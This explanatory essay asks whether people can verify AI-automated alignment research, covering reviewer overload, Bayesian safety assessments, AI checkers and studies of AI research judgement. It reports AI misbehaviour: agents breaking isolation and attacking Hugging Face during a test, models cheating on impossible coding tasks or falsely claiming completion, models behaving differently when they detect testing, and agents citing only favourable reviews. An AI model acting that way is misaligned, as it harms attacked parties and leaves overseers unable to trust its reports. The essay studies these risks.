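A team short of reviewers may struggle to train more if the trainees learn with AI help. In Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments, developers who learned with AI help were worse at reading and debugging code, skills that reviewers need. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin conclude that higher productivity with AI "is not a shortcut to competence" and urge particular care in safety-critical work.

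The experiments randomly assigned people to use AI, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the code review records. The participants were learning something new, which AI researchers do constantly because their tools and methods change every few months. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others, in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of the essays and felt less ownership of them.

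Even people who keep the skills to check AI-written research may stop checking it. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that people who watch a competent automated process tend to disengage, and stop double-checking after the first few results turn out to be right. Researchers have documented this in other kinds of automation. Disengaging is a reasonable response to a tool that is usually right, but it leaves people least alert when a rare and serious error occurs.

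### How many readers it would take

When something goes wrong, people may have to go through a large amount of material. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. METR, one of the outside organisations that investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

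A person who spent one minute on each item would need 29 weeks of full-time work, but METR published its findings less than six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. To work that fast, investigators have to divide the reading among many people, read a sample, or use AI to pick out what matters. Keyword searches would not be enough, because METR also had to judge why the agents attacked. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. If investigators use AI to select the evidence for such a judgement, their account of what one group of AI systems did depends on what another AI system selected as relevant.

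Routine research could produce far more to read than this one incident. If *N* agents each write *p* pages a day and a person can read *r* pages a day, then reading everything takes

*N* × *p* / *r* readers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 30,000 agents, each agent writes ten pages a day, and a careful reader can read fifty. The agents would write 300,000 pages a day, and the company would need 6,000 full-time readers, assuming that every page needs one reader and no two agents write the same thing. If reading one page in a hundred were enough, the company would need only 60 readers, but somebody would have to know which pages to choose.

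At the ratio of 3.1 that OpenAI reported for August 2026, the same rough assumption of ten pages per agent-workday would leave each researcher with 31 pages a day to read. That would take more than half of the working day, and at a ratio of five, reading would take the whole day. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, but those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so the heaviest users may already have far more output than they could read.

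Lermen makes a similar estimate but counts everything the agents write, including their reasoning. He assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week average about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity has, about 3.3-fold a year, that fraction falls to a millionth in four years.

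His estimate is much more extreme because each of his agents writes more than 100,000 pages a day, at 500 words a page, instead of ten. Nobody would want to read most of that, just as nobody asks to read all of a human researcher's notes. A ten-page daily report would be more sensible, but an AI system would have to write it, and it would leave out nearly everything the agent had done. The 6,000 readers in the first calculation would therefore be checking only the agents' summaries of their work.

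### Volume has gone first

The evidence so far fits Bodkin and colleagues' prediction that the volume of AI-written work would overwhelm people before its depth did. Selsam barely looks at code, but that is unlikely to be because he can't follow it, since he helped build a proof checker. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers still engaged with AI-written changes when they got to them, and those changes needed no more rounds of revision than others. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code, which was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, is now about as good.

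There are also early signs that people are losing understanding, such as the employee who cannot tell why everything has broken. But people who have not read a system's code will struggle to explain its failures even if every line is simple. An expert who spends a day on a particular piece of AI-written code can probably still work out what it does, though nobody has tested this systematically inside a leading AI company. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be one way to test it, by requiring researchers to explain their work without AI help.

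## Why an AI's verdict on progress is hard to verify

Suppose people can no longer read enough AI research to judge it themselves, so they ask an AI system whether the work on safety is keeping up, and it answers yes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this answer could be disastrously wrong even if the system is honest and the research behind the answer looks excellent. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). A scheming system could also deliberately slant its research or its verdict, which would make the problem even harder.

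### What the verdict has to establish

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps make the next one safe. The current systems and human researchers look for ways to align the next system, then gather evidence on whether they have succeeded. Someone combines this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new system, which joins the work on its own successor. The chain is meant to lead from today's systems, which people can still check fairly well, to systems far more capable than any person, provided each step is small enough for the previous system to manage.

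An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report or one expert's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues count even a survey of research staff as an implicit assessment. The assessment has to show that the risk is low, and its probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when she forecasts a 10% chance of rain, and anyone can check this by counting days. Nobody can check safety assessments this way, because there will be few generations of AI systems to count and a single failure could be catastrophic.

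If the next system will do research too, people also need to know whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. Small risks add up over a series of such assessments. If each of ten had an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake would be nearly 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because the assessment looks convincing but contains an error that nobody catches. The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next system, but then people would know they had failed and could stop.

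### Tests that stand in for safety

The most informative test of a new drug is to give it to a patient, but the patient may die. A test in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what happens in the body. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* uses this example to describe a trade-off between how directly a test measures an outcome and how safe it is. In AI capabilities research, developers can often move from safer tests to more direct ones in small steps. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can try it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Each trial is riskier and more informative than the last, but the developer can try again after losing money or getting into legal trouble.

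Alignment research may have no such series of steps, so researchers rely on proxies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour, and public benchmarks and automated auditing tools measured their success. The paper acknowledges that these measurements are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. The experiments did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and they checked for damage to other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Even if an oracle accurately reported that automated researchers had reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, someone would still have to judge what this implied for the next system.

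A model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested. According to Lermen, Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When the researchers suppressed these signs, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and researchers could not have learned how much weaker from the transcripts alone.

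In most sciences, later experiments tend to expose earlier mistakes. But people might discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic only when a deployed system did something harmful, perhaps too late to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems must do this kind of research reliably the first time.

Weaker systems do give people some warning. Today's misaligned behaviour is often easy to catch, because the intention appears in the model's written reasoning or the behaviour is obviously deceptive. If abilities keep rising in small steps, what researchers learn from one generation may well hold for the next. The assessment is most likely to be wrong if some ability appears abruptly, or if a method that worked on systems weaker than people stops working on stronger ones. Nobody knows how smoothly abilities will rise, and this uncertainty accounts for much of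 the disagreement over whether automated alignment research can succeed.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI systems' errors may be harder to catch, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. When a task is hard to supervise, this also rewards mistakes that people fail to spot. Suppose some AI-written research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. Suppose training then removes the same share of each kind, leaving 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. If reviewers catch errors at the same rates as before, they now find about 9 and miss about 17. The errors they find have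 fallen by 88%, but the errors they miss have fallen by only about a third, so the research has improved much less than it appears to have. If training also taught the system to make its errors more convincing, the number they miss could rise.

This argument rests mostly on reasoning, and the numbers are invented. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which had learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings, is some evidence of the effect outside research. But nobody has shown how strongly the effect applies to scientific work.

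AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, a file name from which the model being tested could learn the test's purpose. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The example is hypothetical, but other AI systems do have unexpected weaknesses. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that simple tricks can exploit superhuman Go programs. Such cases show that a very capable system can fail in strange ways, but they do not show that reviewers would overlook its failures in research.

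The case for correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, is the strongest of the five. A thousand copies of an AI system have the same weights and learned from the same data, and researchers have measured overlapping errors even between different models. Human scientists share textbooks and fashions too, so they differ from AI copies only in degree.

A large volume of research adds to the problem because more papers can depend on one another in more complicated ways. The code review records are good evidence that people give each piece of work less attention as output rises. Bowkis and colleagues also cite medical research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests. Hidden connections between papers plausibly become harder to spot as the papers multiply, but this claim rests on reasoning alone.

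The safety of a very capable system may depend on arguments that no human can follow. Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), compares asking people to judge such arguments to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner now, but not on the move. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can understand intuitively, although he acknowledges that others think human intelligence can eventually understand anything. The argument is about systems that do not exist yet, and there is little evidence either way.

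Any of these errors could spread further once AI systems choose how to measure success. People now design most of the measures, and AI systems try to score well on them. If an AI system proposed a measure with a subtle flaw, the flaw would affect every later study that used the measure.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if each study behind it is sound, because someone has to combine the studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a simple numerical example shows how much the shared assumption could matter.

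Suppose people start by thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper will certainly report a favourable result if the system is safe, and has a one-in-three chance of doing so if the system is scheming. A favourable paper is therefore three times likelier if the system is safe. All ten papers turn out to be favourable. If they are independent, the probability that a scheming system would produce ten favourable papers is

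(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049.

A safe system produces them with probability 1. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of scheming as

(1/59,049) / (1 + 1/59,049) = 1/59,050 ≈ 0.0017%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look favourable whether or not the system is scheming. A scheming system can then get ten favourable papers because the assumption is false, or because the assumption is true and the system passes ten separate tests by luck. The total probability is

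0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (1/59,049) ≈ 0.050016.

A safe system still produces ten favourable papers with probability 1, so the chance of scheming is

0.050016 / (1 + 0.050016) ≈ 4.8%.

This is about 2,800 times the first answer, although nobody has found a mistake in any of the papers. The table shows the results for fewer and more papers.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption may be false |
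|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 4.8% |

After the first few papers that rely on the assumption, more of them barely reduce the risk. One more paper of the same strength that did not rely on it would cut the risk from 4.8% to 1.6%. No number of additional papers that rely on the assumption could reduce it that far.

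The arithmetic is easy once someone has identified the assumption and estimated how likely it is to be false. If that likelihood were 1% instead of 5%, the chance of scheming would be about 1%, and if it were 20%, about 17%. The result depends almost entirely on that likelihood, which none of the ten papers provides. Estimating it is a hard-to-supervise task, and an assessor who had not noticed the assumption would not try to estimate it.

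Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others don't show up when people compare papers two at a time. Two coin tosses show how this can happen with the statements "the first coin landed heads," "the second coin landed heads," and "the two coins match." Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing this for any two determines the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence how training changes it. If a new model learns to do this, all those papers fail at once.

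Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. Many valued bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices were rising and borrowers rarely defaulted together. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at once.

Evidence from fewer papers would be easier to combine, but if an AI system chose the papers, people would again depend on its judgement of what mattered. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed explicitly mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which could help with the connections somebody has noticed.

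People might instead protect themselves by trusting AI-written research less. Suppose they treated each favourable paper as only 1.5 times likelier if the system were safe than if it were scheming. Ten papers would then leave a 1.7% chance of scheming, much closer to the right answer of 4.8%. But twenty papers would leave 0.03%, and people would again be far too confident that the system was safe. Discounting each paper separately cannot fix a doubt that applies to all of them. People would need to limit how much all the papers together could change their minds, but they would then learn less from the research if it were right.

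### A second AI as checker

A second AI system could check the first one's assessment, as already happens with code. But people would then need to check the second system's verdict, and adding a third system would raise the same problem. Lermen observes that automated oversight needs a reliable, aligned overseer, and that producing one is itself a goal of alignment research.

A second AI checker is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each misses 10% of serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through. In an intermediate case, half of the errors that the first checker misses are undetectable by any system of its kind, and the second catches 90% of the other half. Then 5.5% get through. A third checker would lower this to about 5.05%, but adding more of the same kind could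 not bring it below 5%.

To find out how much two checkers overlap, people need errors that they have identified some other way. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of planted errors the checkers miss, but it would reveal less about errors that nobody has thought to plant.

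The regress can end in something people can observe, which is why they accept some long chains of trust. An airline passenger, for example, relies on inspectors, who rely on instruments that engineers can test against known standards. Methods such as debate between AI systems are meant to end the regress in questions simple enough for a person to answer. But the central judgement in an overall safety assessment is how well the proxies predict the behaviour of a system that nobody has deployed, and that judgement does not obviously reduce to such questions.

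People may also stop checking before they have good grounds for a judgment. Conitzer worries that they will keep approving steps they do not understand because the AI system argues that the steps are safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, experts would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system on an unfamiliar one. Conitzer gives no figures for how often judges defer.

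Conitzer also calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If AI systems did all the later work, people's last piece of alignment research would be creating the system that did it, and that system would either be aligned or not. This objection has force against complete automation, but less against a plan in which people keep testing parts of the work and can still stop it. Conitzer thinks some help from highly capable AI is a good idea.

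### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

Leike is more hopeful, because he thinks work is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but little time to check. Leike adds that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well themselves, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. If evaluation is also easier in alignment research, people can let AI systems do most of the research and spend their own time judging the results.

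Leike's evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had separate committees review the same papers. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong if they share a blind spot. He claims only that the experiment supports his principle for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

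He argues more convincingly that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, then even if people did all the research, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to solve it again for itself. People do persuade one another with arguments and experiments, so evaluating the research must be somewhat easier than producing it.

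The size of that advantage is uncertain. Leike acknowledges exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. Food supplements are another, because buyers have no laboratory to test them in and the market fills with poor products. He is also unsure how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, as when judging a computer program without running it. Someone judging an overall safety assessment also has little such feedback. Even so, in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

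The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*. An AI that learns to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also learns to fool them. Research may be easy to evaluate when it comes from someone who was trying to get it right, but much harder when it comes from a system trained to produce whatever reviewers will approve.

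Mathematics also gives a reason to doubt the general principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The examples that come to mind may be a biased sample, since people prefer to delegate work they can check.

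Defenders of Leike's principle can reply that if a program does not obviously stop, a reviewer can reject it and ask for a clearer one. Leike similarly recommends discarding any AI research that people cannot rigorously evaluate. This policy would prevent many mistakes, but some flawed work looks obviously correct, so reviewers would keep it. And if every adequate solution for a very capable system were too hard to evaluate, people following the policy would have no solution. They would at least know they had none, but a company racing its competitors might not be willing to wait.

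The two sides come closest to addressing the same question when they discuss using AI to help with reviewing. A security flaw in a large program can take weeks to find, but once an AI system has pointed it out, a programmer can often confirm it in minutes, if necessary by carrying out the attack. So evaluating software with AI help can be much easier than producing it. But confirming one flaw doesn't establish that no others remain. After a hundred rounds of finding and fixing flaws, the reviewer still has to decide whether the AI system has stopped reporting them because the program is secure or because the system can't find those that remain.

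An overall safety assessment includes a claim of the second kind, that the system has no hidden objective. Leike's principle therefore gives good reason to expect that people with AI help can reject much bad research, but less reason to expect that they can confirm a favourable verdict. Such verdicts are probably easier to confirm in the experimental parts of alignment research, about which Carlsmith is more optimistic.

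### The same faults in human science

Human scientists want approval, share assumptions and publish more than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment research contains systematic errors too, and that at any given time most of it could be wrong without anyone being able to tell. Physics corrected itself when it abandoned the aether, but psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has been worse at correcting its errors. A field can also become less reliable over time.

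People who reject an AI system's verdict are therefore left with a human one, which is not necessarily better because it is based on the same proxies and open to the same mistake about shared assumptions. Human researchers have the advantage of being less alike than copies of one AI system, and they work slowly enough for critics to respond. But AI systems could recheck every calculation in a thousand papers, which no human team would do.

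Bowkis and colleagues claim only that, after human review, AI-written alignment research could contain more errors than equivalent human work. To find out whether it does, researchers need hard problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results appeared too late to be in an AI system's training data, or tasks that specialists can judge reliably but non-specialists cannot. In those tasks, the non-specialists would stand in for experts, who may one day be unable to judge AI research.

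## How well AI systems judge research now

Researchers can test an AI judge on questions whose answers they can check later, such as which of two methods will score higher or whether experts on a topic would accept a paper about it. The AI's score means little without a human score to compare it with, and human experts disagree about research more than outsiders might expect.

### How far human experts agree

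NeurIPS, the AI conference that Leike cites, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021 they differed on 203 of 882 (23%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees deciding at random would have differed on about 35% of papers.

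The 23% disagreement rate that NeurIPS observed in 2021 falls to 16% if a borderline acceptance and a rejection count as agreement. It rises to about 27% if the count excludes the 118 papers, out of 882, that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which the study treated as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using records from ICLR, another large AI conference, and its result for 2021 matched the 23% at NeurIPS.

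Most of the committees' agreement was about which papers to reject. In 2021, each committee accepted about 200 of the papers, but only 99 were accepted by both. One committee chose 29 papers for special prominence and the other chose 25, but they both chose only three of the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

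Agreement with a committee is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer. The committees accepted only about 23% of papers, so an AI system that rejected everything would have agreed with either committee about 77% of the time, as often as the two agreed with each other.

Agreement also doesn't show that a committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores were correlated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result is a reason to be cautious about training or grading an AI judge on reviewers' scores.

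### Predicting which idea will work

Benchmark results give a firmer standard than reviewers' opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked it which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and at least one idea in every test pair came out after the system's training data ended. The system was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and that could look up older papers.

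On 45 pairs about language processing, the system chose correctly 29 times (64%). The majority vote of five experts was correct 22 times (49%), no better than a coin toss. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared view of what works, because five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time on average.

The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than they would spend before committing to a project. Forty-five pairs are also too few to measure the system's lead precisely. Taking only the best expert on each topic would raise the human score to 60%. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which no experts attempted, the system scored 77%. It scored 64% on unpublished projects, some based on ideas an AI system had proposed.

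Frontier models without the special training scored about 50% on the full set. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they showed each pair twice in opposite orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. These models probably had some skill but depended too much on the order of the ideas.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar benefit from training. They trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it chose the better one 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the much larger GPT-5. The skill carried over to recent results in fields outside language processing.

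Training therefore seems to matter more than model size here, but it requires thousands of past comparisons with known winners. Developers have no such record for overall safety assessments. They could train a model to predict benchmark scores and hope that its judgement carries over to safety, but neither study tested anything like that.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than predicting how much either will help. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues published *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, which tests five recent models on 269 changes to machine-learning programs. AI systems had proposed the changes for eight tasks from old public competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. For half of the changes, these systems were told to make the program worse in a plausible way,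 so that a model could not score well by always predicting improvement.

Each model received the task, the current code and score, the idea and the new code, and then predicted the new score. The table shows how well the predictions matched the results. The last column is an estimate of how much a researcher would gain by running only the idea the model ranked highest out of many, as a share of the gain from the idea that was actually best.

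| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction of change right | Gain from the model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 36% |

This is useful for deciding what to run first, but it does not replace running the experiment. Bansal and colleagues also found that accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variation for detecting abusive comments but 39% for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2% to 81% across tasks. Checking a model's predictions on one kind of problem would therefore reveal little about how far to trust them on another. The study includes no human scores, so it cannot show whether experts would do better.

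In the natural sciences, AI models predict experimental results about as well as human specialists do. *SciPredict* (2026) tested both on experiments published after March 2025. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and the specialists about 20%.

AI systems can also be much better at explaining a result than at predicting it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances made after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the correct mechanism behind an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, the leading models were right only 44% to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. These models are several releases old, and newer ones may do better. The gap still matters for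 an oracle, because readers convinced by its explanation of a mechanism may trust its forecast too much.

### Choosing experiments and reading the results

Researchers also have to decide what to try and what the results mean, a skill they call taste. The most favourable evidence for AI systems comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

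The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best of at least two experts on each problem, which makes the result more impressive.

The models did worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could not tell a small improvement from luck. An AI system with this habit could report progress that had not happened, even if it was being honest.

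All eight problems came with a quick and accurate score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score and how they calculated it, and Claude Opus 5.0's advantage over the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 understates the model's advantage, and with only four problems the drop could be chance. But the drop is in the expected direction, and people who ask whether safety research is going well have no such score to give the oracle.

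Models seem less able to rank their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose follow-up experiments, predict whether each would reach a threshold set in advance, and rank them. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' top-ranked experiments turned out to be the most valuable more often than random picks would have, but they were not measurably better than the experiments the models had proposed first. The models had searched the literature before forecasting, but fresh copies of the same models that had read only the paper and the proposals forecast about as accurately.

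AI systems also judged which of these experiments were valuable, so the study partly measures whether AI systems agree with one another. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then measured how closely these matched human papers from 2026. The proposals reached 18% of the human level. A proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it, but human experts who did not know which ideas came from AI also preferred the real papers, especially when judging how likely an idea was to succeed. They gave the lowest marks to AI proposals that resembled no human paper.

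People are not reliable judges of untested ideas either. Kanke cites experiments by Si and others in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers had carried them out.

### Agents that reviewed their own papers

All these tests cover separate parts of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole process. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables has been given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments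 on each question. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

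The agents did not claim that their papers were good. Each could send drafts to a second AI agent that saw only the paper and a review form, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", one grade higher than the human verdict on the paper on personas and two grades higher than the human verdict on the paper on tables. It raised many of the same objections as the authors. For the paper on tables, it pointed out that the failure of six measures did not prove that no measure could work.

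But the agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. The reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents mentioned its favourable opinion in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

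An oracle with these habits would correctly report that the research was weak, but might not make clear that the whole approach had failed. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Other AI judges err in the opposite direction. Kanke, Ho and others (2026) found that language models lean strongly towards approval when asked whether research proposals are sound.

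Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. The team repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in most of the same ways. Nobody has yet published the same test for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

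Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. One of three that Sakana submitted to a workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference that year, with some human help in preparing it. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one of two committees rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten papers of that quality would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

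### False claims of success

An oracle's verdict would rest partly on what other AI systems report about their own work, and those reports are sometimes false. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations from earlier in 2026, which used coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These figures measure different behaviours, so they do not show which model is more honest.

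They also do not mean that 29% of a model's reports are false, since most tasks are possible. Suppose a model finishes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. If one task in ten is impossible, about 3% of its claims of success are false. If half are impossible, about 22% of its claims are false. Its claims would therefore be less trustworthy at the frontier of research, where nobody knows in advance which tasks are possible.

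Newer models have done better in research settings. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search for results obtained by breaking the rules of the task, for example by training on test data. It found none among the final submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.8 designed and ran its own experiments, and one of 48 final submissions broke the rules.

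These low rates are encouraging but hard to compare with the earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks and instructions to discourage cheating, and every task could be solved honestly. Their auditor was built on Claude Opus 5.5. People confirmed each violation it reported, which protects against false alarms but not missed violations.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records themselves and found no serious attempt to misrepresent results. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught every error before it reached the final paper. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers. So one AI system can catch another's false claims, at least when it has the original data and has been told to check.

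### Mistakes that different models share

Recent tests show that models from different companies share some weaknesses, which makes a second model's opinion less useful as a check. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large effects, so averaging their predictions would not correct the error. When a change had an effect of two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 and the worst about 0.5.

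Models also tend to propose the same ideas. In Kanke's study, 44% of the proposed experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone. One paper included an argument that its method was correct, and the four larger models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all proposed the same check of that argument first, whether they worked alone or in teams. The check may have been sensible, but consulting more than one of these models would not have produced a different first suggestion.

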